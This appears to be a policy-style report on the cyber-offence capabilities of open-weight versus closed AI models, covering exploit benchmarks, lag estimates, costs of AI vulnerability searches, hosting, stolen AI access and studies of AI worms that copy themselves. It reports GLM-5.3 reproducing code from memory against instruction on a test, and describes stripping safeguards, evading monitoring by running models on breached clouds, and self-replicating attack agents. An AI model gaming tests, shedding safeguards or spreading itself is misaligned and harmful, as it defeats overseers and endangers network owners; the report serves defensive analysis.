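AISI previously measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The narrow tasks provide better evidence that the lag has since shrunk, because both new results on them, 4 and 5 months, are below that range, while the results on the simulated network are not. The lag has probably shrunk, but this is not well established, because there are only two new models and the 2025 evaluations were published only as a summary figure.

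AISI gives less weight to the ranges because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the security skills for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan. The ranges have no defenders or defensive software, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty.

The study probably underestimates the open models slightly, since AISI did not adapt its prompts or tools for them. The effect may be larger for some models, such as GLM-5.1, whose results varied widely with the prompt in Galea Curmi and Wilde's experiment. Refusals hardly affected the results. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, usually one involving reverse engineering, but complied after a few retries. Both open models were much cheaper to run than the closed ones they matched.

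The study's biggest limitation is its end date. The closed models that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched all came out by February 2026. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had observed. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

The narrow tasks are also more relevant than the range to flaws in network hardware. An attack on the range begins after the attacker has gained access to the network, and a flaw in a router or VPN gateway might provide that access.

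### A test of exploit writing

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public test of exploit writing was hard enough to measure it. Two harder tests appeared soon afterwards, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. Anthropic employees wrote the paper, and the company ran the Claude models on both tests. The developers of ExploitBench, one of the two tests, also verified the results for that test.

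ExploitBench comes from Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. It tests models on 41 flaws, all since fixed, in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the fix, which reveals where the flaw is, and has up to 300 turns to build an exploit.

Lee and Brumley divide the work into 16 capabilities, and the score gives credit for partial success. The easiest capabilities are reaching the faulty code and making it misbehave. The model then has to gain control over some of V8's memory and escape from the V8 sandbox, a barrier that confines the damage from such flaws. The final stage is arbitrary code execution. Software checks each capability without a human or AI judge. The harder checks are repeated with memory arranged differently each time, so an exploit that relies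 on one lucky arrangement will fail.

The test therefore produces two results that are easy to confuse: the average share of the 16 capabilities that the model achieved, and the number of flaws for which it achieved code execution. A model can score 30% on the first without writing a complete exploit.

Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. Anthropic gave it three trials in the standard version of the test and three in a version that reminds the model how many turns it has left. No other model achieved code execution in either version, though one did so on two flaws with a proprietary harness.

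### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. Between those dates, Britain's AISI and America's CAISI jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It had improved at the early stages of writing an exploit, but it did not achieve code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20. If s is set at a single complete exploit, the lag behind Mythos Preview was therefore still growing in July, more than three months after a closed model had reached that level.

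On "The Last Ones", a 32-step cyber range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3 completed all the steps in one of its ten runs. Four publicly available closed models had already completed the range, and the best two did so in 6 and 7 of their 10 attempts.

Kimi K3 could take over a whole simulated company network but could not write one complete browser exploit. The network was an easier target because it has an intentional path through it and no one defending it, whereas V8 is among the most closely examined software in the world. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

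The institutes ran only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of the way Moonshot hosted it. CAISI normally combines many tests into a single scale, where a score 400 points higher means ten times the odds of solving a task. It placed Kimi K3 on that scale using only ExploitBench, so the model's score is less certain than the others'. The comparison also favours the closed models in one respect, because the institutes tested them with safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

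### GLM-5.3 by its developer's own scores

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four weeks after Kimi K3's release. The model's download page, *GLM-5.3*, lists its scores, including results on ExploitGym, the other new test that Cheng and colleagues describe.

ExploitGym covers many more targets than ExploitBench. Researchers at UC Berkeley and other institutions collected 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many other open-source projects. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw, a proof of vulnerability and a running copy of the target. It has to run its own code on the target with privileges it should not have, and use them to fetch a secret value. The usual time limit is two hours, and the standard version of the benchmark switches off some of the target's defences.

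Z.ai also used CyberGym, an older test with 1,507 tasks, which it says measures the discovery of vulnerabilities. Cheng and colleagues call it a "vulnerability-reproduction benchmark", because the flaws are already known. The table compares Z.ai's figures for its two models with those for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai used 869 of ExploitGym's tasks.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
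|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, tasks solved | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench, average share of capabilities | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 2 hours | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 6 hours | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 scored higher than both closed models, but its lead over Fable 5 is only 0.7 points, or about 11 tasks, which could easily be chance. On ExploitBench, it was more than 20 points behind both closed models. On ExploitGym, it solved about half as many tasks in two hours as GPT-5.6 Sol did. CyberGym seems to be nearly saturated, so ExploitBench and ExploitGym are a much better guide to how these models compare.

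When GLM-5.3 was released, it still trailed Mythos Preview on ExploitGym. In two hours, Mythos Preview solved 157 of 898 tasks (17%) using the intended flaw, or 226 counting other ways in. GLM-5.3 solved 105 of 869 (12%) in two hours and 130 (15%) in six. Opus 4.6, one of the strongest closed models in February, had solved only 15 tasks, so GLM-5.3 had closed most of the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough because the conditions differed: Z.ai calculated the models' working time from their typical speeds instead of using a clock.

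Z.ai has an interest in high scores, but it reports its own model well behind the closed ones on the harder tests. Its ExploitBench figures for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 also agree with those of the two government institutes. This agreement supports Z.ai's method only if Z.ai measured the figures itself, and its notes do not make clear whether it did.

### GLM-5.3 according to CAISI and Anthropic

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that CAISI considered the model similar to Claude Mythos in its ability to automate exploits.

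Anthropic reached much the same conclusion on 29 September, writing in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits for ExploitBench's flaws in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), compared with 56 of 410 (14%) for Mythos Preview.

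This difference is well within chance. Suppose that both models really have the same success rate and that every attempt is independent. The best estimate of the shared rate, p, is 106 successes in 820 attempts, or 0.129. The standard error of the difference between the two models is then

√(p × (1 − p) × 2/410) = √(0.129 × 0.871 × 2/410) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 percentage points. The actual difference is 1.5 points. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about half the time.

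The models may still differ. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 3-point advantage for GLM-5.3 to a 6-point advantage for Mythos Preview, and 6 points would be a large difference when the success rate is around 13%. The uncertainty is probably even larger for predicting results on other software. The 410 attempts were presumably ten at each of the 41 flaws, and a model that exploits a flaw once is more likely to exploit it again. For that purpose, the effective sample size is closer to 41 than to 410.

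The lag now depends heavily on the matching rule. Under the tolerant rule, GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, and the lag to the release of GLM-5.3's weights was 4.7 months. Under the strict rule, it had not caught up, because it scored 50 and Mythos Preview scored 56. That lag had reached 5.7 months by the day Anthropic published its results and was still growing.

Success per attempt may also be the wrong measure for an attacker, who can try many times and needs only one success. Fifty successes could mean that GLM-5.3 exploited 5 flaws every time or 40 flaws about once each, and the totals don't show which. The 14% success rate sounds so much worse than the 21 of 41 flaws that Mythos Preview exploited in May because a flaw counted towards the 21 if any of six trials succeeded, while the 14% is an average for single attempts.

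Anthropic also used an internal test with 100 randomly chosen tasks in which a model has to take control of a compiled program's execution. Mythos Preview succeeded on 6% and GLM-5.3 on 4%. Kumari reports that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed every task, and Tom's Hardware reports the same for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These success counts are too small to rank the models reliably. If two equally good models had four successes between them, one of them would have all four about one time in eight.

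Anthropic has a reason to stress the dangers of a free competitor, because it sells closed models and has called for more regulation. But CAISI reached a similar conclusion, which makes Anthropic's results easier to believe. In May, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. If GLM-5.3 counts as one, that forecast was too long, because it took just over three months.

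The evaluations of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 also show how suddenly a lag can change. In July, the best open model the institutes had tested could not complete a single exploit on ExploitBench. In August, Z.ai announced an open model that could do so about once in every eight attempts. An evaluator would have found a large and growing gap on this test in July, but might have found almost none in September.

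### Ability and access

Evaluators usually compare models without safeguards, but most people can use the closed models only with them. For an attacker, open models may therefore compare better with closed ones than the scores suggest. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests but failed against the safeguarded Claude models.

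Anyone with the weights can also modify the model. Anthropic made a version of GLM-5.3 that refused only 6% of harmful requests, according to Tom's Hardware, and Kumari writes that it could still do most of its normal tasks. Attackers may therefore first be able to use an ability freely when an open model matches a closed one on a test, even if the closed model has been on sale for months.

### From browser engines to firmware

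Matching Mythos Preview on V8 does not mean that GLM-5.3 would match it on a router. ExploitBench provides the flaw, its fix and a program that runs on an ordinary computer. With firmware, a model has to find the flaw itself, often in decompiled code, and test it on an emulated device that may not start.

Another reason for caution is that a model may remember the code used in a test. The AI security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws deliberately inserted into open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model had reconstructed code from memory in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot the changes. In some runs this gave GLM-5.3 an early clue, and in others it only supported a finding the model had already made.

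Memory would help much less with a manufacturer's own code, which has never been public, though it might still help with the open-source components in the same firmware. Irregular has seen closed models work from memory too, so memory makes tests on open-source code less reliable but doesn't necessarily favour the open models. In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did.

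GLM-5.3's training may also have inflated its scores on these tests. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its improvement came from further training. Axios reports that Z.ai trained the model on cyber tasks in controlled environments. If those tasks resembled the public tests more than they resembled work on firmware, the scores would overstate how well the model does on routers.

However, routers often have weaker defences than browsers, and command injection needs no memory exploit. Kimi K3's score of zero out of 41 is therefore poor evidence that it couldn't take over a router. Simple flaws require much less capability than code execution in Chrome, and open models may have reached that level long ago. FirmAgent's results with DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, suggest that some already had by then, at least with a good harness.

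One of Anthropic's experiments with GLM-5.3 is more relevant to network hardware than any of the tests. Researchers used the model to look for unknown flaws and found exploitable ones in wireless drivers, graphics drivers and what Kumari calls "network-facing device software". She does not name the devices, give the number of flaws or say whether an attacker would have to log in. Because the researchers worked with the model, it is hard to tell how much of the work it did by itself.

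### Why the estimates range from 4 to 14 months

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the lag at 6 to 7 months in October 2026, near the top of AISI's range. Lbath and colleagues estimated a longer lag of about 8 months across twelve benchmarks, and 10 to 14 months when they compared the first documented uses on real software.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
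|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Open models released from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on narrow tasks | 4 |
| | GLM-5.2 on a simulated network | Almost 7 |
| | DeepSeek V4-Pro on narrow tasks | 5 |
| | DeepSeek V4-Pro on a simulated network | At least 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks | About 4 |
| Anthropic's results, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on ExploitBench | 4.7 if the scores count as equal |
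| Z.ai's results, August 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on ExploitGym | Not yet matched |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open models and the closed frontier | 6 to 7 |
| Lbath and colleagues | Twelve benchmarks | About 8 |
| | First documented use on real software | 10 to 14 |

The estimates differ partly because they use different open models. An estimate based on the best open model of the month will show a shorter lag than one that includes weaker models, which is why AISI's own results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro differ. The estimates also depend on the period they cover. If the lag has shrunk since 2025, an average that includes older models will be longer than the current lag.

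The length of the tasks also seems to matter. Both open models AISI tested did worse relative to closed models on the long network attack than on the narrow tasks. Irregular's results on multistage attacks also suggest this. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Pogorelec writes that this followed a progression Irregular had seen in closed models beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If GLM-5.3 is about as capable at such attacks as GPT-5.2 was then, it is 8 months behind. This is a guess, because Irregular may only mean that open models are developing in the same direction.

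A model may be able to find flaws in real software on the day of its release, but its use is documented only once somebody has tried it, confirmed the results and published them. The developers of closed models often do this themselves and announce the finds with the model. Open models usually depend on outsiders, who start after the release and may then have to wait for fixes, as Provos did. Lbath and colleagues also set a higher standard than a test score, because they require most of a system's results to hold up.

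The 10-to-14-month gap therefore probably overstates how far open models trail in ability. It may be closer to the delay before anyone notices that ability in practice. Attackers don't publish their results, so a defender who waits for a documented case could be several months late. The shorter estimates from tests are a safer basis for planning, even though the tests used software quite unlike a router's.

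### The closed models to match since September

Mythos Preview is no longer the leading closed model. In August, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were already well ahead of GLM-5.3 on both exploit tests, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber have led the closed models since September. At the end of October, GLM-5.3's result was still the strongest Irregular had recorded for an open model.

If the 4 to 7 month lag reported by AISI applied to the new closed models, open models would match them between January and April 2027. The time between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench would suggest late January or early February. On ExploitGym, however, GLM-5.3 had not matched the April model by August, so a forecast based on that test would be later.

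## How much compute discovery takes, and who can get it

Once an open model matches today's best closed ones, anyone can download it, but few people own computers that can run it. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks attackers, calls the cost of premium models and high-performance computing "one of the primary barriers" to attackers' use of AI, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). If so, a shortage of compute might mean that only a few people can use the model to find flaws, even after its weights are public.

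A small search for flaws on another company's servers costs tens of dollars. Renting a server that can host an open model privately costs more than $10,000 a month, and training a model of that level from scratch probably costs more than $10 million.

### The cost of one success

The same agent with the same instructions may find a flaw on one run and miss it on the next, so people run it many times. If each run succeeds with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in n runs is

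1 − (1 − p)^n

because (1 − p)^n is the chance that every run fails. If a run costs c, the expected cost per success is c/p. A $20 run that succeeds one time in fifty therefore costs $1,000 per success on average.

The chance p that a single run finds a flaw is usually unknown until someone has done the search, but it can be measured on a known flaw. Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes a quick test of OpenAI's o3 model on flaws he had already found in the Linux kernel's file-sharing server. According to Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel*, o3 found a known flaw in 8 of 100 runs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet found it in 3. At those rates, o3 would have a 57% chance of finding the flaw in ten runs, and Claude 26%. For a 95% chance, o3 would need 36 runs and Claude 99. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones should need fewer runs.

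In Anthropic's search for unknown flaws in the OpenBSD operating system, Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about 1,000 times for less than $20,000 in total. The worst flaw they found was the 27-year-old one that Provos later used to test IronCurtain. It lets a remote attacker without a login crash any OpenBSD machine that answers ordinary network traffic, but it doesn't give the attacker control.

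The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. If one run in 1,000 succeeds, the expected cost of finding the flaw is $20,000. A second search of 1,000 runs would have a 63% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would take about 3,000 runs, or $60,000.

Because the estimate rests on a single success, the 95% confidence interval for p is wide, from about 1 in 180 to 1 in 40,000. This puts the expected cost between $3,600 and $790,000.

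The cost also depends on what counts as a success. The same search produced several dozen other findings, so if there were about 40, each cost about $500. An attacker who needs a remote takeover rather than a crash should expect to pay far more than the average cost per finding. Anthropic paid about $10,000 for several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, and the FFmpeg flaw it describes in most detail would be hard to turn into an exploit.

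### When the runs are not independent

In Anthropic's 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, Mythos Preview first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, and each agent then concentrated on a different file. This made agents less likely to report the same bug hundreds of times, but it also left most of them with almost no chance of finding any particular flaw.

If the runs have different probabilities, the chance of at least one success becomes

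1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If only one of the 1,000 agents looks at the right file, and it has a 50% chance of noticing the flaw, the search finds the flaw half the time, compared with 63% under the simple formula. The expected cost of finding it is still $40,000 ($20,000 per search divided by 0.5), unless somebody already knows which file to examine.

Flaws that every run misses can cause a bigger error. Suppose a model has a 20% chance per run of finding each of half the flaws in a product, and no chance of finding the rest. Its average success rate is 10%, so the simple formula predicts that 20 runs will find 88% of the flaws. They will actually find about 49%, and further runs will add almost nothing. Mixing cheap models probably worked so well in HoF-Bench because different models missed different flaws.

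Checking false reports adds a cost that c/p does not include. In Forescout's search of network stacks, researchers' time may have cost several times as much as the models.

### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

In mid-October 2026, OpenAI ran the largest search with published costs, using agents to look for flaws in the latest Linux kernel. The agents ran on a model that was unreleased at the time, which ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities* identifies as GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November.

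One group of agents first picked out the security-relevant parts of the kernel that a user with few rights can reach. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI* report, this left 5,034 targets with about 2.8 million lines of code, or 7% of the kernel. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* reports that a second group read that code and flagged 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours, and that other agents tried to trigger each one on an isolated virtual machine and reproduced 1,724 (74.7%).

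The agents then attacked a standard desktop system with its usual protections on. They wrote 1,169 exploits that gave an ordinary user root access, along with 291 proofs that the kernel leaked information. Some root exploits relied on the same flaw, so OpenAI counted 948 distinct flaws. The run cost $1,213,430 in OpenAI credits.

| Result | Number | Total cost divided by number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 2,308 | $526 |
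| Flaws reproduced | 1,724 | $704 |
| Working root exploits | 1,169 | $1,038 |
| Distinct flaws exploited | 948 | $1,280 |

A candidate that failed the reproduction test could still be a real flaw. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* reports that incorrect analysis by the model explained only 3% of the 584 failures. The firmware candidates that Finite State could not prove may also be real.

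The agents' successes also needed checking. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 root exploits, but OpenAI's reviewers found that 20 of them reached root through a different unknown flaw from the one assigned. Without the review, OpenAI would have credited these working exploits to the wrong flaws, and a fix for the assigned flaw might not have stopped them. The company tightened its rules and added an independent check of which flaw each exploit uses.

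All 948 flaws are local, meaning an attacker can use them only from inside the machine, for example through an account with limited rights. Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) states that they do not by themselves let anyone in from the internet. On a router, such a flaw could be a second step after a remote attacker has taken over a program with few rights. But that step is often unnecessary, because many programs on routers already run as root, as OpenWrt's address service does. OpenAI's run is therefore good evidence of what a huge search costs, but it is not evidence that AI can find a way into a router.

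The price per exploit is falling quickly. In July, a run with GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 local root exploits for $513,690, or about $3,090 each. October's $1,280 was almost 60% lower, even though developers had been hardening the kernel in between. OpenAI also tried its new system on an adapted version of kernelCTF, a hardened kernel for which Google pays rewards. It got 21 root exploits for $32,936, or about $1,570 each, only 23% more than the $1,280. Many more attackers could afford $33,000 than $1.2 million.

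OpenAI sells the model, and TechRadar thought the report read like "guerilla marketing", but the Linux developers' reaction makes the findings more credible. By the end of OpenAI's ten-day scan and analysis, they had fixed 61 of the 948 flaws and were preparing patches for another 43, while 299 were under public discussion. If these groups don't overlap, other people already knew of about 43% of the flaws, so many were no longer secret.

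According to Infobae, OpenAI considers its costs an upper limit because it expects better tools to make the process cheaper. However, the $1.2 million does not include the cost of the researchers who reviewed every exploit and patch. An outsider also could not have paid for the same search in October, because the model was not for sale.

### What an open model saves

When AISI measured the lag between open and closed models, it also compared their costs. It calculated what the tests would cost on the open models at their developers' advertised prices. The costs per task cover only tasks that both models solved on every attempt.

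| Work | Closed model | Open model | Closed model's cost as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| One range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.6, $85 | GLM-5.2, $46 | 1.8 |
| | Opus 4.5, $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, $1.19 | 71 |
| One narrow task | Opus 4.6, $15.17 | GLM-5.2, $6.12 | 2.5 |
| | Opus 4.5, $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, $0.28 | 45 |

The costs per task are also costs per success, because p was 1 for both models. The range figures are only costs per attempt, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $1.19, did not get as far as Opus 4.5. A model that costs a forty-fifth as much can fail far more often and still cost less per success. DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost $2.80 per success if it succeeded on only one task in ten. If it can't find a flaw at all, p is zero and more attempts won't help.

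A provider's list price may be more or less than the cost of running the model, because the provider may add a large profit or sell at a loss to win customers. AISI ran the open models through other companies' services and notes that the real compute costs may vary. The bill also depends on how the agent works. DeepSeek's bill for 100 million tokens was only $1.19, just over a cent per million, probably because an agent resends much of the same text at every step and DeepSeek heavily discounts repeated text.

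The model provider's bill doesn't include some costs, such as the computers that run the emulated routers and the people who prepare the targets and check the results. The list price also applies only to customers the provider accepts. An attacker may have to get around refusals, open new accounts after a ban, or pay a reseller.

### Hosting a model privately

The main obstacle to hosting an open model privately is memory. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, the numbers learned in training, and a server must keep all of them in memory to run the model at a useful speed. At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, that takes 744 gigabytes (GB). Rounding each parameter to 4 bits halves this to 372 GB but can make the model somewhat less accurate. GLM-5.3 has the same base model, so it should need the same amount of memory.

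The graphics processors (GPUs) that run most large models usually come eight to a server. The table gives the memory left over in three common Nvidia configurations. Some of that memory must hold the text the agents are working on.

| Server | Total memory | Left over at 8 bits | Left over at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s, 80 GB each | 640 GB | Does not fit | 268 GB |
| Eight H200s, 141 GB each | 1,128 GB | 384 GB | 756 GB |
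| Eight B300s, 288 GB each | 2,304 GB | 1,560 GB | 1,932 GB |

One server is therefore enough. At an assumed rental price of $2 to $4 per GPU per hour, eight H200s cost $16 to $32 an hour, or about $11,500 to $23,000 for 30 days. A security company, a well-organised criminal group or any government could afford that. A hobbyist could rent the server for a weekend for $770 to $1,540.

Private hosting doesn't necessarily save money. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token range run with GLM-5.2 cost $46, enough to rent the H200 server for just under two hours at $3 per GPU-hour. To match the list price, the server would have to process about 14,500 tokens a second, counting repeated input. It might reach that rate with many agents working at once, but a single agent would leave it idle most of the time. For most attackers, the main benefit of hosting is that nobody can refuse or read their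 requests. A rented server protects them less than one they own, because the provider has a customer record and can end the contract.

### Training a model from scratch

Training needs far more compute than hosting, because the model has to process trillions of tokens and adjust its parameters as it goes. A common rule of thumb puts the number of calculations at six times the number of parameters in use times the number of tokens. Large open models typically use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose that a model of GLM-5.2's size uses 40 billion at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens. The total is then

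6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²⁴ calculations

If a GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, this takes about 5 million GPU-hours, or more than three months on a cluster of 2,000 GPUs. At $2 to $4 per GPU-hour, one successful run costs $10 million to $20 million. The developer also has to pay for failed experiments, data and staff.

DeepSeek's own figures are lower but of a similar order of magnitude. The company estimated that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, its December 2024 model, cost about $5.6 million in rented GPU time, excluding earlier research and experiments. In 2025 it reported spending another $294,000 to train V3 further into DeepSeek-R1, the model FirmAgent uses. The two figures add up to about $6 million.

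The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability also falls over time. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about threefold each year. If that also holds for finding vulnerabilities, matching a model that cost $15 million in 2026 would cost about $5 million in 2027 and less than $2 million in 2028. The estimate covers language models in general, so it is only a rough guide to cyber skills. Starting from someone else's open model is much cheaper, and a developer can save more by training on a stronger model's answers (distillation).

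| Need | Approximate cost | Who can meet it |
|---|---|---|
| One search through a paid service | Tens of dollars to $20,000; $1.2 million for a search like OpenAI's | Individuals for small searches; companies, criminal groups and states for large ones |
| Hosting a model of GLM-5.2's size | $11,500 to $23,000 a month | Most companies, organised criminals and states |
| Training such a model from scratch | $10 million to $20 million for the final run, plus research and staff | AI developers, large technology companies and wealthy states |

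Compute limits who can create such a model much more than who can use one, because anyone can download the trained model for free once its developer publishes the weights. GTIG's remark about cost applies to attackers who want premium closed models or very large searches. It does not mean that a group able to rent one server would have trouble running GLM-5.3 against a router's firmware.

### Compute at someone else's expense

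Some attackers break into a company's cloud account or steal the keys to its AI services, then run models at the company's expense. Google calls this "LLMJacking". Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that Google's Threat Intelligence Group and its incident-response business, Mandiant, found fraudulent charges that in some cases exceeded $100,000 in a day and reached $1 million before the attackers lost access. The victims were financial, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region.

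The thieves often resell the access. One criminal service, Jet Night, offers supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models for about $60 a month, while comparable legitimate subscriptions cost $100 to $250. Someone who supplied it with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million, or about $2 a call. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a botnet that made millions of calls in about 24 hours before the victim's credentials stopped working. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* gives resale prices of $0.10 to $25 per million tokens.

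At list prices, $1 million would pay for 50 searches like Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, or most of OpenAI's kernel run. This doesn't show that the thieves searched for flaws. Google thinks making money is one of their main aims, and they can resell access to customers who want it for many different purposes. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports that Google expects criminals to favour stealing access to AI models over stealing computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

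Prices on criminal markets suggest that access is still scarce. Google found that the average price of stolen accounts for AI services more than doubled in 2026, according to SecurityBrief US. Some attackers instead get anonymous access to premium models through intermediary software and automated account registration, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026).

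A stolen key may stop working at any moment, as Jet Night's repeated outages show. An interruption matters little to a search for flaws made up of many short runs, which can resume with another key, but it would ruin a training run that needs thousands of connected GPUs for months. A stolen key also leaves the closed model's safeguards in place, so a thief using someone else's key to Opus may meet the same refusals that Provos met with his own.

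Stolen GPUs avoid the second problem, because the thief can install an open model on them. In one intrusion that Google investigated, the attacker got into a company's cloud environment with an access token a developer had accidentally exposed. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* reports that the attacker built a private AI system there, requested a higher limit on Nvidia RTX 6000 GPUs and kept several large machines running at the company's expense. These cards have at most 96 GB of memory each, so GLM-5.2 at 4 bits would need at least four of them. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google suspects UNC6508, a China-linked espionage group, of running models inside cloud environments it had breached, which also reduces outside monitoring.

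### Models that fit on one GPU

A smaller model needs much less hardware. One with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so it fits on a single 80 GB GPU. Two laboratory studies from 2026 tested whether models of this class could attack other machines and copy themselves onto them.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, gave models access to vulnerable web applications on a test network. An attempt succeeded if the agent took over a machine and started a working copy of the model there. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model running on a single A100 GPU, succeeded in 33% of attempts, the same rate as the closed GPT-5.4. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 6% to 19%, so a model's size and hosting cost don't reliably predict its ability. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, but it copied Qwen's weights because its own are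 not public.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Earlier worms carried a fixed set of exploits, but this one used an open-weight model on a single GPU to work out an attack for each machine it reached. The researchers released it on an isolated network of 33 Linux, Windows and internet-connected devices, all with common vulnerabilities. The worm ran without human help in 15 trials of seven days each.

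On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, took control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines (70%) and copied itself to 20.4 (62%). The paper puts the share of the network exploited at 73.8%, but that figure matches the share of identified vulnerabilities that the worm exploited.

Guan and colleagues conclude that each new infection costs the attacker nothing, because the worm runs the model on its victims' computers. That works only if some victims have suitable GPUs. A router doesn't, but a worm of this kind can still use it to reach other machines while a stronger computer elsewhere on the network runs the model. In a small office without such a computer, the worm would have nowhere to run a new copy of the model.

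The worm also spread slowly, reaching about three machines a day. WannaCry, a conventional worm, encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding, so a company that monitors its network might have noticed it early. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) therefore separates controlled demonstrations like this one from evidence of attacks outside a laboratory.

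Neither study shows that a small model can find unknown flaws in firmware. The researchers supplied machines with known kinds of weakness, and even the three vulnerabilities newer than the worm's model had public descriptions, which the model read during the attack. Small models that had to search for new flaws, such as Gemma-4-31B on Conduit, have done much worse than larger ones. However, known flaws may be all an attacker needs against a router whose owner has not installed the fixes.

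## How one lab's lead is lost, and whether devices can be fixed in time

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can decide who uses the model, but it can't stop other developers from building one just as good. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 so that selected organisations could repair their software first. How much this helps router owners depends on how long Anthropic's lead lasts and how long repairs take.

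### How soon OpenAI caught up

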